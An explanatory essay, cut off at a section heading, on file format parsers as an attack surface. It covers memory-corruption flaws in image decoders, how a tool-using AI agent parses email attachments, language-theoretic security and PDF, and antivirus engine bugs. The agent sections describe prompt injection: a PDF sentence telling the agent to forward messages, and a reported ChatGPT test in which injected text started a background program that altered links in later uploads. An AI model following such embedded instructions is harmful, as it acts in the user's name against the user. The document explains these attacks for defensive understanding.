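# File format parsers as an attack surface of tool-using AI agents

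## How a program reads a file, and what happens when an AI agent opens one

A parser is code that reads a sequence of bytes, such as a file or a network message, and turns it into a structure the rest of a program can use. Every program that opens a document, shows a photograph or plays a song contains at least one. Parsers matter to computer security because they process data made by strangers. Anyone can send a file, and the receiving program has to parse it before it can determine much about it. For decades, attackers have taken over computers with files designed to trigger a bug in a parser.

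Tool-using AI agents now run parsers too. Such an agent is a large language model connected to other programs it can call, such as file readers, web browsers and command shells. The model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An agent that sorts a mailbox or checks invoices opens the files itself, often while logged in to its user's accounts. It mostly uses the same parsing libraries as mail programs, phones and web servers, so it inherits the flaws in those libraries. The language model adds another weakness, because it may follow instructions that a stranger has written into a file.

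### Formats and parsers

A file is stored as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and a file format is a convention for what those numbers mean. Most formats begin with a short header that describes the rest of the file. In an image file, the header includes the width, height and number of colour channels. The data follow, usually in blocks. Many blocks begin with a length field, which gives the size of the block, and the parser uses it to work out where the next block starts.

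A parser that expands compressed data has to reserve memory for the result beforehand, and it often takes the amount from the header. The size in the header can differ from the actual size of the expanded data, and whoever made the file controls both. Mondoo's *GHSA-vc68-257w-m432* describes a flaw caused by such a mismatch in the open-source library for OpenEXR, an image format. The decompression code ignored the actual size of the result and read up to the size derived from the header, so leftover contents of memory ended up as pixels in the picture.

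A file can also contain other files. A Word document is a ZIP archive of text files and images, and an email carries its attachments encoded within its own text. Each layer has its own header, and the headers can contradict each other. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, describes such a case in *CVE-2026-45696* (2026); a CVE is a public identifier for one known flaw. The OpenEXR library copied pixels out of JPEG 2000 data inside an EXR file, but it counted them using the width given in the outer file, so it could read past the end of the inner image. Version 3.4.12 fixed this. Quarkslab's *Patch analysis of Apple iOS CVE-2025-43300* traces an out-of-bounds write to Apple's code for reading DNG photographs that contain JPEG data. Apple fixed the flaw in August 2025, after attackers had reportedly used it.

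A parser does a lot of arithmetic on numbers that a stranger chose. It reads the header, reserves memory based on it, expands and copies the data, and passes the result on. Few common formats have a complete formal grammar, which is a finite set of rules defining exactly which files are valid. With one, a program could check a file before doing any of this.

### Memory corruption in Apple's OpenEXR decoder

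When the arithmetic goes wrong, the result is often memory corruption: the program reads or writes outside the memory that it set aside for a piece of data. C and C++, the languages of most decoders, do not check for this on their own. (A decoder is a parser for media, which turns compressed image, audio or video data into pixels or sound.)

CVE-2026-86869, a flaw that Apple fixed in September 2026, shows the mechanism with small numbers. The flaw was in Apple's decoder for EXR files. OpenEXR, the project that maintains the format, describes it as the film industry's professional image format. The visual effects company Industrial Light & Magic developed EXR in 1999 and released it publicly in 2003, according to FileInfo's *EXR File Extension*. The format allows 16 or 32 bits for each colour value, compared with 8 in an ordinary JPEG.

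A pixel made of red, green and blue takes up 12 bytes if each value is 32 bits, or 4 bytes. Many programs work internally with a fourth value, alpha, which records how transparent the pixel is and brings the total to 16 bytes. If the file has no alpha values, the decoder fills them in. According to docs.rs' *image 0.25.2*, the documentation of an unrelated EXR decoder, a missing alpha becomes 1.0, meaning no transparency. The same picture can therefore have three values per pixel in the file and four in memory, and the code that reserves the memory has to leave room for all four.

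Apple's decoder, by the account in Intruder's *CVE-2026-86869* (2026), reserved 12 bytes per pixel and wrote 16. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, held in memory in one piece, that comes to:

- reserved: 100 × 100 × 12 = 120,000 bytes
- written: 100 × 100 × 16 = 160,000 bytes

The last 40,000 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The figures 12 and 16 come from a summary that Intruder, a security company, generated automatically, so they may be inaccurate. Apple's description confirms that the error was an out-of-bounds write, which Apple fixed with better bounds checking, but it doesn't give any sizes.

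The harm from such an overrun depends on what is stored next in memory. The overrun happens in the heap, the pool of memory from which a program reserves space as it runs. The next block may hold part of another picture, a piece of text, or the address of code that the program is about to run. Overwriting these at random usually crashes the program. An attacker who controls what the decoder writes, and can predict what the next block holds, may be able to control what the program does instead. Researchers call the result a weird machine, a computer that the program's developers never planned.

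An iPhone can decode EXR images, though few owners have ever knowingly received one. Apps on Apple's systems open pictures through a shared library called ImageIO. Groß (2020), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, found that ImageIO chooses a decoder by testing the first few bytes of a file against each format on its list. For JPEG, it checks three bytes. The list also included OpenEXR, icon files and several camera formats. The sender's bytes therefore determine which decoder runs, and all of these decoders belong to the attack surface, which is all the code that an outsider's input can reach.

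A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim, because software processes the file on arrival. According to Intruder's summary, an EXR image sent through iMessage could reach the faulty decoder when the device made a thumbnail or indexed the photo library. A social media post on the same page reports that the finder confirmed this on a real iPad but did not show code execution, so the evidence for this flaw supports only a remote crash. The severity score of 6.5 out of 10 is based on the more cautious assumptions that the user has to act and that a crash is the only damage.

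Two weeks after the EXR repair, Apple fixed another out-of-bounds write with worse consequences, this one in its CoreGraphics drawing framework. An attacker could use a crafted file to exploit the flaw and run code, and Apple believed that someone had used it against a small number of people, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.7.1 Fixes Vulnerability Used in Targeted Attacks* (2026). Meta's product security team had reported the flaw (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026).

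The same Apple framework had trouble with EXR files ten years earlier. Talos' *Apple Image I/O EXR Color Component Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2016) describes a heap overflow caused by a crafted file. The format's open-source library has had flaws too. Silvetti, Tirenna and Daprelà's security audit, *OSTIF OpenEXR* (2025), reported an overflow that a forged size field could cause, and header values with no upper limit, which could use up all of a machine's memory. Miscounted channels also occur in other formats. According to GCVE (2026), a public register of flaws, code in a JPEG XL library reserved room for one number per pixel and then used it as if it had room for three. Apple's software used the affected open-source code, and Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* lists the flaw among that version's fixes.

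Such errors are still turning up. Apple's September 2026 updates fixed 273 flaws of all kinds, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026), which connects the number to AI-assisted bug hunting. One of those updates, iOS 26.7, included the EXR fix and contained only security fixes, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 26.7 With Security Fixes* (2026).

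### One email through an agent

Suppose a user types "summarise this email and its attachments". The email comes from someone outside the company and carries a PDF, a Word document and a ZIP archive of photographs. Products differ in their components, but a typical agent built from common ones would take the following steps.

The agent's harness, the ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls, downloads the message from the mail server. It logs in with an access token, a stored credential that the user granted once and that often covers the whole mailbox. A mail library, such as Python's email module, then splits the message into its parts and decodes the attachments. This is already parsing, and it happens in the same process that holds the token unless the developer has separated the two.

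**Type detection.** The harness now has to determine what type of file each attachment is. The sender chooses both the file name and the type label in the message, so many systems check the file's first bytes instead. They use libmagic, the library behind the Unix "file" command, which works in much the same way as ImageIO. The sender also wrote those bytes, so the check can select a parser but can't establish that the file is sound.

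Python's zipfile module or the C library libarchive unpacks the ZIP archive, and also the Word document, which is internally a ZIP archive. Each extracted file goes back to type detection, so the sender can nest further formats inside the archive. A very small archive can expand to an enormous size, so a careful developer limits both the unpacked size and the depth of nesting.

**Decoding and text extraction.** The files then go to a document loader, a library that extracts their text and passes it to a model. For the PDF, the loader may call Poppler, written in C++, or pypdf, written in Python. The photographs may go to Pillow, a Python library that relies on C code for many formats, and a voice memo would go to FFmpeg. The agent's developer may have chosen few of these directly. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* points out that libheif, a decoder for a photo format common on phones, usually reaches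 production systems inside larger packages such as ImageMagick, libvips and Sharp, or in ready-made system images.

This code runs with the rights of its process. On a laptop, a file reader that an agent starts in the ordinary way has the rights of the user's account, which usually include access to the user's documents and saved keys. Hosted services tend to use a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what code can do even if an attacker controls it. Sandboxes vary a good deal in strength.

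In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park inferred the layout of ChatGPT's data analysis tool from the running processes and from what the server inside the sandbox could do. An upload starts a Docker container, a walled-off environment with its own files and processes, running Debian Linux 12. Kubernetes, a program for running large numbers of containers, manages it. Inside the container, a small web server built with FastAPI receives the file from OpenAI's machines and stores it in a folder. The server also receives Python code and passes it to a Jupyter kernel, the process that executes the code and returns the result. An attacker who took over a parser in that kernel would control the container and the user's uploaded files, but would still have to break out of the container to reach anything else.

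**Conversion to tokens.** A tokeniser, such as OpenAI's tiktoken, splits the extracted text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number. For photographs, a separate encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers that the model can process alongside the text. The user's request, the harness's standing instructions and the text of the attachments all end up in one sequence. Markers can show where each part begins, but the model relies on its training to treat the parts differently, and no mechanism comparable to a file permission enforces the difference.

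**The reply and the next tool call.** The model only takes in and produces tokens, so it cannot access files or accounts by itself. Its output may be a summary or a request to the harness, such as to follow the link in the PDF, search the mailbox for an earlier invoice, or answer the sender. If the harness's rules allow the action, the harness carries it out with the user's access token. Text from a stranger's attachment can therefore influence actions taken in the user's name.

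### Three ways a file does harm

A malicious file can corrupt a parser's memory, as in the EXR case. In the email example, the danger is mostly in unpacking and decoding, which happen before the model receives anything. The model's resistance to manipulation doesn't help here, because the attack is over by the time the text arrives. The remedies are those of ordinary software security: fixing the flaw, rewriting the parser in a language that checks bounds, or running it in a sandbox.

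A file can also use a feature that the format's designers intended. Office documents can contain macros, which are small programs that run inside the document. Some formats let a file load content from a remote server, which tells the sender that someone has opened it, and certain formats for storing AI models can run code while a program loads them. The parser is following the format's specification, so there may be no bug to fix. Defenders then have to disable the feature or block the format, and lose its legitimate uses.

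Even a harmless file feature can cause an error when a program that later processes the file isn't built to handle it. In June 2024, Park tested ChatGPT by uploading an Excel file that contained a hyperlink, and the Jupyter kernel hit an error parsing it. The sandbox's web server did not handle the error properly, and the user saw only a generic failure message. OpenAI fixed this in December 2024. Park argues that attackers could use such weaknesses to crash services or get malicious content through, though the test produced only a failure.

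Finally, a file can carry a prompt injection, which is text in untrusted data that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a sentence in the PDF might tell the reader to forward the ten latest messages to some address. A person would find that odd and read on, but a model may treat it as part of its task. Sandboxing the parser does not prevent this, because the parser is working correctly and the sentence leaves the sandbox as part of the extracted text. Restricting which tools the model may call after reading untrusted text, and requiring a person to approve the calls, can limit the damage.

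One of these kinds of harm can lead to another. Park showed that instructions injected into ChatGPT could start a background program in the sandbox, and that this program could then change the links in documents the user uploaded later. The sandbox confined the program and deleted it when the session ended, but a session could last several hours, and users pass such documents on to colleagues. The injected text led to running code without any memory corruption, and the changed links left the sandbox in files the user had reason to trust.

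### What an agent changes

A person who receives an unexpected attachment can choose not to open it. Company security training relies heavily on that choice, but phones partly remove it by processing images on arrival. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) examines a 2023 attack on an employee of a civil society organisation in Washington. The attack exploited flaws in ImageIO and in Apple's Wallet. According to Citizen Lab, the research group that captured it, the attack could compromise iPhones with no interaction from the victim.

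An agent opens many more kinds of file without the user choosing to open them. A messaging app typically makes previews for a limited set of media, while an agent told to summarise attachments opens Word documents, spreadsheets, archives and whatever else its document loader supports. "Zero-click" does not fit perfectly, because the user asked for a summary, but the user did not decide to open a particular file from a particular sender. If the agent runs on a schedule, or starts whenever new mail arrives, the user does nothing.

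A person working through a mailbox may open a few dozen files in a day, while an agent can open thousands overnight, including old ones that nobody would have looked at again. An attacker needs only one of them to reach a vulnerable parser. Failures are also easier to miss when an agent opens the files. A person notices when a viewer crashes on a certain file, but an automated system may log the error, restart the process and try the file again.

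The third change concerns credentials. An agent's tokens let software act without asking each time, and a hosted agent may hold tokens for many users at once. The difference from a personal computer is easy to overstate, because a compromised desktop viewer can often reach the user's open sessions and saved passwords. A service can also run each job in a fresh container and delete it afterwards, which hardly anyone does when opening attachments by hand. If the access tokens stay outside the container where the parser runs, such an agent could well open a hostile PDF more safely than its user would. This does not protect against prompt injection, because the model's next tool call still uses the tokens, wherever the harness keeps them.

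## Language-theoretic security, and its test on the PDF format

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and requires the program to recognise each input in full before using any part of it. *The Science of Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2011) argues that a huge share of insecurity comes from formats and protocols that no program can process securely without solving a provably unsolvable problem. For such a format, careful coding and testing would never be enough, and the format itself would have to change. How far this applies to everyday files depends on a few results from formal language theory.

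### The Chomsky hierarchy

In that theory, a language is a set of strings. Valid dates form a language, and so do valid PDF files. A formal grammar sets out the rules of a language, and a recogniser is code that only decides whether a given string belongs to it. In the 1950s, the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into levels, each of which needs a more powerful recogniser than the one below.

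A date such as 2026-12-05 belongs to a regular language, the lowest of these levels. The recogniser reads it from left to right and stores only its position and a few facts, such as the month, which it needs to reject 31 February. Because the amount it may need to store is fixed in advance, the recogniser can be a finite automaton, which consists of a list of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and character.

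Nested brackets need more memory. The string "([])" is balanced and "([)]" is not, and to tell them apart a recogniser has to remember every bracket that is still open. Since brackets can nest to any depth, no fixed number of states is enough. A stack is. The recogniser puts each opening bracket on top of the stack, and each closing bracket has to match the top one, which it removes. If the stack is empty at the end, the string is balanced. The grammar fits on one line, where S stands for any balanced string:

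S → nothing, or ( S ) S, or [ S ] S

This grammar is context-free, because the rule for S applies wherever S occurs, whatever surrounds it.

A length-prefixed record is above the context-free level of the Chomsky hierarchy. In *Seventy Years of Parsing*, a 2026 workshop paper, Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith use the example of a number followed by that many letters, so "3aaa" is valid and "4a" is not. The recogniser has to interpret the digits as a number and then count the letters, which a stack alone can't do in general. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) classify any format in which one value determines the structure of another part as context-sensitive or above. This includes most network protocols and many file formats, because they have length fields.

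The class of languages at the top needs the full power of a general-purpose computer to recognise. A format is in this class if a file's validity depends on what a program inside it does. The recogniser may then run forever on an invalid file, so it can't always give an answer.

### Whether two parsers agree

The level matters because most formats have several parsers, and security often depends on their agreement. For example, a mail gateway may check a file with one library, and the recipient may open it with another. A program can always determine whether two finite automata accept the same strings. It runs both on the same input and records the pair of states they are in. If the automata have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the program can examine every pair that some input leads to. The automata accept the same strings unless one accepts and the other rejects in at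 least one of these pairs.

A stack can grow without limit, so this method fails for context-free grammars. No other method works for all of them either, because the question is undecidable. It is decidable for deterministic context-free grammars, a smaller class in which the parser always has at most one possible next step. This class includes nested brackets but not palindromes, because a parser reading from left to right has no way to detect the middle of a palindrome.

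| Level | Example | What the recogniser has to remember | Can a program always decide whether two grammars define the same language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | a date | a fixed number of facts | yes |
| Deterministic context-free | nested brackets | a stack | yes |
| Context-free in general | words that read the same backwards | a stack, with guesses | no |
| Context-sensitive | a length-prefixed record | up to an amount proportional to the input | no |
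| Turing-recognisable | a file that is valid only if the program inside it stops | no limit | no |

The result rules out a tool that can decide, for every pair of parsers, whether they agree. It may still be possible to prove that two particular parsers agree. Tests can also find many disagreements, but a test that finds none doesn't prove that the parsers agree.

It is also not enough for parsers to agree on which files are valid, because two parsers can accept the same file and read it differently. Any such difference in how two programs read the same input is called a parser differential. Sassaman and colleagues describe one in certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. An attacker asked a certificate authority to certify a name that contained a zero byte. The authority's software relied on the name's stated length, so it read the whole name, which ended in a domain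 the attacker owned. Some browsers treated the zero byte as the end of the name, so they read only the first part, which was the address of a well-known payment service. Both the authority's software and these browsers accepted the certificate, and the browsers trusted the attacker's site.

Lucas and colleagues distinguish plain equality from structural equivalence, which requires two grammars to produce the same parse tree, the structure that a parser builds from its input. Structural equivalence is often the more useful property for security, and it is decidable for all context-free grammars, whereas plain equality is not.

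### The rules, and the faults they are meant to prevent

Momot, Bratus and colleagues turn the theory into a working method in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*. A developer first defines the acceptable input with a grammar that is as simple as possible, preferably no more complex than deterministic context-free. The program passes every input to a dedicated recogniser, whose code follows the grammar rule by rule. If the input doesn't conform, the program rejects it without processing it further. The rest of the program handles only accepted input and can rely on everything the grammar guarantees.

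The recogniser should also have no more computing power than the language requires, because attackers may be able to use the surplus. Momot and colleagues give the example of Elasticsearch, a search engine that let users include scripts in their queries. The scripts were in a general-purpose programming language, and the developers' filter for dangerous scripts missed a feature of that language, so attackers could run code on the server. A small query language without such features would very probably have prevented this.

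Contrary to this method, many programs scatter their input checks through the code that processes the input, a practice called shotgun parsing. When a check on the second half of a file fails, the program may already have acted on the first half, and its state is then hard to predict. This also makes the code hard to audit. Nginx, a widely used web server, had a parser of about 2,300 lines with 57 branching statements and 272 clauses for single characters. According to Momot and colleagues, an overflow in its handling of a length value took more than ten years to discover, although the developers of Apache, another web server, had dealt with a very similar bug in 2002.

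Heartbleed, the best-known bug of this family, was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. One type of message carries a short text and its length, and the server sends the text back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the actual one. If the stated length was too large, the reply included whatever came next in the server's memory. The fix was to discard such messages, as a recogniser for the protocol would have done from the start. Momot and colleagues classify the bug as permissive processing of invalid input. The OpenEXR flaw described earlier, in which code measured an inner image by the width of the outer file, is similar because the code didn't compare two values that had to agree.

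The list of faults also includes parser differentials. Android phones once checked an app's signature with a Java program and installed the app with a C++ program. The two programs read the same ZIP archive differently, so an attacker could get one set of contents verified and another installed. The fix eventually included using the same parser for both steps.

To estimate how much the method could prevent, Momot and colleagues reviewed the 47 flaws that OpenSSL reported between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that 35 of them, about 74 percent, would not have occurred if the library's design had avoided the faults on their list. They attributed 13 mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to the processing of invalid input. The remaining 12 of the 47 mostly concerned cryptography or the timing of parallel operations. The figure is at best a rough guide to how many flaws the method would prevent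 in an image decoder, because it covers only one library and the researchers were judging their own method from bug reports.

### Weird machines

LangSec researchers use the term "weird machine" to explain the harm from malformed input. A weird machine is an unplanned computer that an attacker can make from a corrupted program. Dartmouth College's *What are Weird Machines?* traces the term to a talk that described exploitation as finding such a machine inside the target and programming it through input. The early papers used the term loosely, and Dullien later defined it formally in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

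Dullien starts with the intended machine, a finite-state machine that does exactly what the developer had in mind. The actual program only emulates this machine on a real computer, which has far more possible states. They divide into three groups:

all states = sane states + transitory states + weird states

A sane state represents a state of the intended machine. A transitory state occurs between one sane state and the next, and always leads to the second. Every other state is weird. When a bug puts the computer into a weird state, the program's ordinary code keeps running, and each further input changes the state in ways nobody designed. The inputs then work as the instructions of a new computer, and an exploit is a program, written in these instructions, that breaks a security property of the intended machine.

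Complex programs tend to give an attacker more opportunities, but the details of the code matter too. Dullien illustrates this with a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, and releases a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. One version keeps the pairs in a plain array, and the other uses linked lists, in which each entry records where the next one is. Dullien's hypothetical attacker can stop the program at any moment and flip one bit of memory outside the processor's registers.

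In the linked-list version, changing a single link makes the server read other data as a password and its secret, which lets the attacker obtain someone else's secret. Dullien proves that in the array version, the flipped bit gives an attacker almost no advantage. An attacker without it could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra messages, a small number compared with the roughly four billion possible passwords.

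The proof covers a toy program, and Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems. In 2021, attackers built a weird machine from the JBIG2 image format, which showed that a real decoder can supply a great deal of computing power. A recogniser is meant to reject inputs that lead to weird states. It can't prevent weird states caused by hardware faults, which Dullien's definition also includes.

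### Why PDF resists a grammar

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the approach on widely used formats. Its SafeDocs programme covered PDF, the NITF imaging format, and streaming protocols such as DNS and MAVLink, according to the PDF Association, the industry body for PDF. In a talk at the 2021 LangSec workshop, Kathleen Fisher cited DARPA's announcement of the programme, in which the agency attributed 80 percent of the issues in the CVE database to failures of input validation. That category is broad, but the figure explains why DARPA was interested.

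PDF is a hard case partly because of its byte offsets. A PDF file consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images. A viewer normally starts near the end of the file, where it finds the position of a cross-reference table that lists the byte at which each object begins. This lets the viewer show page 400 without reading the 399 pages before it. It also means the objects can be in any order, with unused bytes between them, and two entries in the table can point into the same stretch of data. Lucas and colleagues call this use of offsets "seek". They find that context-free grammars can't express it, and neither can calc-regular languages, a newer class that researchers designed to handle length fields.

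The offsets are also fragile, because inserting one byte near the beginning of the file makes every later offset wrong. Many viewers then scan the file for anything that looks like an object and build a new table. Their methods differ, so two viewers can reconstruct different documents from one damaged file. Galois' *Modern formats, in brief* counts about 60 PDF viewers on platforms in active use. Momot and colleagues blame the built-in tendency to correct faulty files for the popularity of PDF and Flash among attackers. They point out that a separate checking program can't distinguish malicious malformations from those the viewer will harmlessly repair.

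A PDF can also embed other languages, including several image formats, JavaScript, and fonts. TrueType fonts in turn include small programs that adjust the shapes of letters. Whether anyone can check all this depends on what "valid" means. Lucas and colleagues note that checking the syntax of an embedded script is feasible, and that the ISO standard for PDF requires only this. If a file counted as valid only when its scripts ran without error, validity would be undecidable. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a recogniser for PDF, only one that can verify everything the file will do.

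### What SafeDocs built

The programme's best-known result is the PDF Association's *Arlington PDF Model*, a machine-readable description of PDF's objects. The association says the model is derived directly from the PDF 2.0 standard and is free to use. It consists of plain text tables in which each row describes one key of an object. The columns show, among other things, whether the key is required, whether the object may inherit it from another object, and whether its value must be a reference to an object stored elsewhere in the file. According to the LangSec abstracts, in 2021 the model defined 514 kinds of object with 3,551 keys and array elements, and more than 5,000 rules. The standard itself has about 1,000 pages.

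A program can use these tables to check a file. Wyatt (2021), the PDF Association's chief technology officer, presented the model and showed some of the errors that such a checker reports. In one file, a TrueType font contained its own description directly, where the standard requires a reference to a separate object. In another, a thumbnail image lacked the required key that states its subtype. A viewer might well display both files without reporting an error.

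The Arlington model is not a complete grammar for PDF, and the PDF Association stresses that developers still have to use it together with the standard. It describes PDF objects and the relations between them, but not how to parse a file's bytes into those objects. For that task, SafeDocs funded several data description languages, in which a developer defines the format and a tool generates the parser. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* reports that within a few months the company designed one of these languages, DaeDaLus, built first prototypes of its parsing algorithms and used it to define the surface syntax of PDF objects. A team led by BAE Systems wrote a PDF parser and validator in a theorem-proving language so that they could prove properties of the code.

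Bratus's *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design* lists a public collection of about eight million real PDFs among the programme's results. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory added files that are more likely to cause trouble, taken from the bug trackers of software projects. The programme needed such collections because files in circulation don't always follow the standard, and a recogniser that rejected a large share of them would find few users.

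Researchers can also compare parsers. Michael Robinson argued at the 2021 workshop that a single parser's acceptance of a file is weak evidence that the file complies with the format, because both the parser and the standard may have bugs. Robinson instead ran a set of parsers on each file, collected all their error messages, and used a statistical test to separate compliant from non-compliant files. The test needs samples of both kinds but no formal specification. The LangSec (2026) abstracts report a later, similar comparison of parsers for pickle, a format for AI models.

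### What changed in PDF

Writing the rules in a machine-checkable form exposed problems in the standard as well as in the files. Wyatt (2020) reported that the team had checked the model against existing PDFs and Adobe's own description of the format, and that the work had led to corrections and clarifications in the final draft of the new edition. The PDF Association groups the changes into removed ambiguities, corrected errors, and places where the text now follows established practice. The problems included details of spelling and capitalisation, which can determine whether a program finds a key.

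The changes that follow established practice are concessions, made where enough software had deviated from the standard in the same way. They still improve security, because developers can then implement the deviations deliberately and consistently.

Some developers have adopted the model, but uptake is limited. BFO, a company that sells a PDF library, built it into a release in December 2022, and the makers of veraPDF, a program for validating PDFs, published a preview of a checker based on it. In another talk, Wyatt (2021) mentioned a discussion group on securing PDF within the ISO committee for the format. The PDF Association described the model as under active development in June 2023. A developer or an archive can use a checker to find out that a file is malformed, but this does not protect a viewer, or an agent's document loader, that opens the file anyway.

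Bratus drew stricter lessons from SafeDocs for military sensor systems. The model must specify the format down to individual bits, including every relationship between values, and tools should generate the parsing code from that model. High-assurance systems should not use hand-written parsers. Bratus also advises against input sanitisation in these systems, which means searching input for known dangerous sequences and altering them, because validity usually depends on the whole message and attackers have used such alterations to make harmless input harmful.

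### Objections

Designers of military systems can choose their formats, but everyone else must use existing ones. Lucas and colleagues place eleven common formats and protocols in their hierarchy, and only two, web addresses and JSON, are context-free. PNG images, ZIP archives, email's MIME format and PDF all fall outside that class, so the limit that Momot and colleagues recommend excludes most of what arrives as an attachment. Momot and colleagues consider Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, usable within the limit if designers avoid complex dependencies, but Lucas and colleagues put it outside the context-free class.

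For many of these formats, the objection is weaker than the classification suggests. A length field moves a format up the Chomsky hierarchy, but reading a number and then counting is easy. Calc-regular languages, introduced in 2017, allow length fields, and a recogniser for them runs in linear time. PNG fits into this class except for its checksums, which a program can verify after parsing. At the 2021 workshop, Jakoby, Leuther and Lucks presented a way to convert length-prefixed data so that ordinary tools for context-free languages can process it, and they rejected the idea that length prefixes are hazardous in themselves. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the Chomsky hierarchy doesn't accurately capture the data formats people have designed. PDF remains difficult on any of these measures, and of the seven classes in their comparison, only Turing machines can handle it.

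A program can also accept only part of a format. Dejector, a 2005 tool described by Sassaman and colleagues, starts from the database queries that an application is supposed to send. It reduces the grammar of the query language SQL to the rules those queries need and rejects everything else. An organisation could similarly restrict incoming PDFs, for example by refusing scripts and all but a few image formats, though some legitimate documents would then fail to open.

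A harder problem is that people want broken files to open. Under an old principle of internet engineering, developers should be liberal in what they accept, and a viewer that rejects a damaged invoice seems worse to its user than one that displays it. Momot and colleagues reply that if a program has to support a faulty sender, its developers should add the deviation to the specification, so that the recogniser covers it and reviewers can see it. The revision of PDF 2.0 did this for some deviations, but it can't cover them all, since files can break in any number of ways. A service could also repair the file in an isolated process and pass on the result only if it satisfies the grammar, though the repair code would then need its own protection.

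Brady and Smith also note, in a 2026 LangSec workshop paper, that validating input at every function boundary slows programs down enough to deter developers. Their tool analyses the source code to find where checks are necessary, and skips values that have not changed since the last check. Generated parsers can contain bugs too. Paranjpe and Tan tested several parsing libraries with altered grammars and found bugs in them.

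A valid file can pass a perfect recogniser and still trigger a bug in the code that follows. Apple's EXR flaw may be an example. If the published summary is right, the decoder reserved too little memory for an ordinary picture without transparency values, and any EXR grammar should accept such a picture. One step in Fisher's outline of high-assurance input validation is to ensure that the rest of the program correctly handles everything the grammar allows. This step is ordinary program verification, and a grammar helps only by defining precisely which inputs the program must handle.

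The computer scientist Erik Poll has pointed out a different gap. Many injection flaws arise when a program passes data on to another program, and the parser that first read the data may have worked perfectly. For example, the surname O'Brien is valid in a form, but if a program pastes it directly into a database query, the apostrophe can end the quoted text early, and the database then reads the rest as part of the command. The program should build its query through an interface that keeps data separate from commands, rather than reject the name. Some programming languages can enforce this separation by tracking what kind of text each value contains.

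Sassaman and colleagues discussed injection at length, and Dejector checks the finished query just before it reaches the database. Momot and colleagues count injection as a failure to validate input, and none of the seven faults they list covers passing data on. This is a serious omission for AI agents, because prompt injection enters when the agent passes a document's text to the model. Some researchers have proposed a grammar for the model's input too.

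## Antivirus engines, the earlier programs that opened every file

An antivirus scanner can rarely just reject a malformed file, as a program that follows the LangSec method does, because it has to find malicious software in whatever arrives. That software may be inside a damaged archive or an obscure format that another program on the same computer will open. Scanners therefore open strangers' files automatically and support a very wide range of formats, which makes them the closest predecessor of today's file-opening agents.

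Much of a scanner's parsing code exists because attackers disguise their programs. They use tools called packers, which compress a program and so change its bytes but not what it does. Antivirus companies write a dedicated unpacker for each common packer. For the rest they use an emulator, a simulated computer where the scanner can run the program and watch it. Microsoft's engine also handled dozens of archive formats, including one from the Amiga home computer, according to the bug report reproduced in Exploit-DB's *Microsoft Security Essentials / SCEP (Microsoft Windows 8/8.1/10 / Windows Server)* (2017). It had its own JavaScript interpreter, which made up only about 2 percent of Defender's code, according to the REcon talk *Reverse Engineering Windows Defender's JavaScript Engine* (2018).

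Antivirus scanners open files automatically. Microsoft's engine attaches a filter to the file system and inspects what other programs write to disk, including browser caches, attachments and downloads that the user has not yet confirmed. It ignores file extensions and identifies a file's format from its content, much as Apple's ImageIO does. Because scanners need access to every user's files, for a long time they ran under the most powerful account on the machine, SYSTEM on Windows and root on Linux and macOS.

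### Symantec's unpackers

From 2015 to 2017, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero looked for flaws in a series of antivirus products. By May 2016, these included products from Trend Micro, Comodo, Kaspersky Lab, AVG and Avast, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Symantec AV Engine Exploited by Just Sending an Email*.

The Symantec findings were among the worst. Ormandy (2016) traced CVE-2016-2208 to the unpacker for ASPack, a commercial packer. A packed program has one field for its size in memory and another for the amount of data in the file. The unpacker reserved memory based on the first and copied data based on the second, without checking that the data would fit. Ten years later, Apple's EXR decoder had a similar flaw, reserving space for one size and writing another.

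On Linux and macOS, the overflow happened in a process with root privileges. On Windows, Symantec ran the unpacker in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and Symantec (2016) confirmed that the faulty parsing took place there. An attacker who controls the kernel controls the whole machine, so sandboxes around ordinary programs no longer help.

Because Symantec's scanner intercepted all file activity, an email could trigger an attack without the victim opening anything. The attack could therefore have spread from machine to machine as a worm. When Ormandy sent Symantec a sample file, the company's mail server crashed after its scanner unpacked the file.

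All Symantec and Norton antivirus products shared the engine. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016), a US government alert, listed 24 affected products. Ormandy reported the flaws in late April 2016, and Symantec fixed the ASPack unpacker on 16 May through the automatic update that also delivers virus definitions. The other repairs took until 28 June, when Symantec (2016) listed seven more flaws in code for RAR, ZIP and CAB archives, PowerPoint files, email and other formats. Norton products updated automatically, but administrators had to install new versions or patches for several business products, including Endpoint Protection on Windows and the scanners for mail servers.

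Symantec wrote in its advisories that the usual result was a crash, although it added in the June advisory that an attacker might be able to run code. This understated the danger of at least the PowerPoint flaw, for which Ormandy had written a reliable exploit that worked against the default configuration. Neither Symantec nor US-CERT knew of any real attacks.

Some of the flaws came from open-source unpacking libraries whose code Symantec had included in its engine and not updated for at least seven years. Dozens of publicly known flaws in those libraries affected its products. An earlier advisory, Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI-07-040* (2007), describes heap corruption in Symantec's code for CAB archives, which used values from the file without checking them. The advisory came out eight months after the report to the company.

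### Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine

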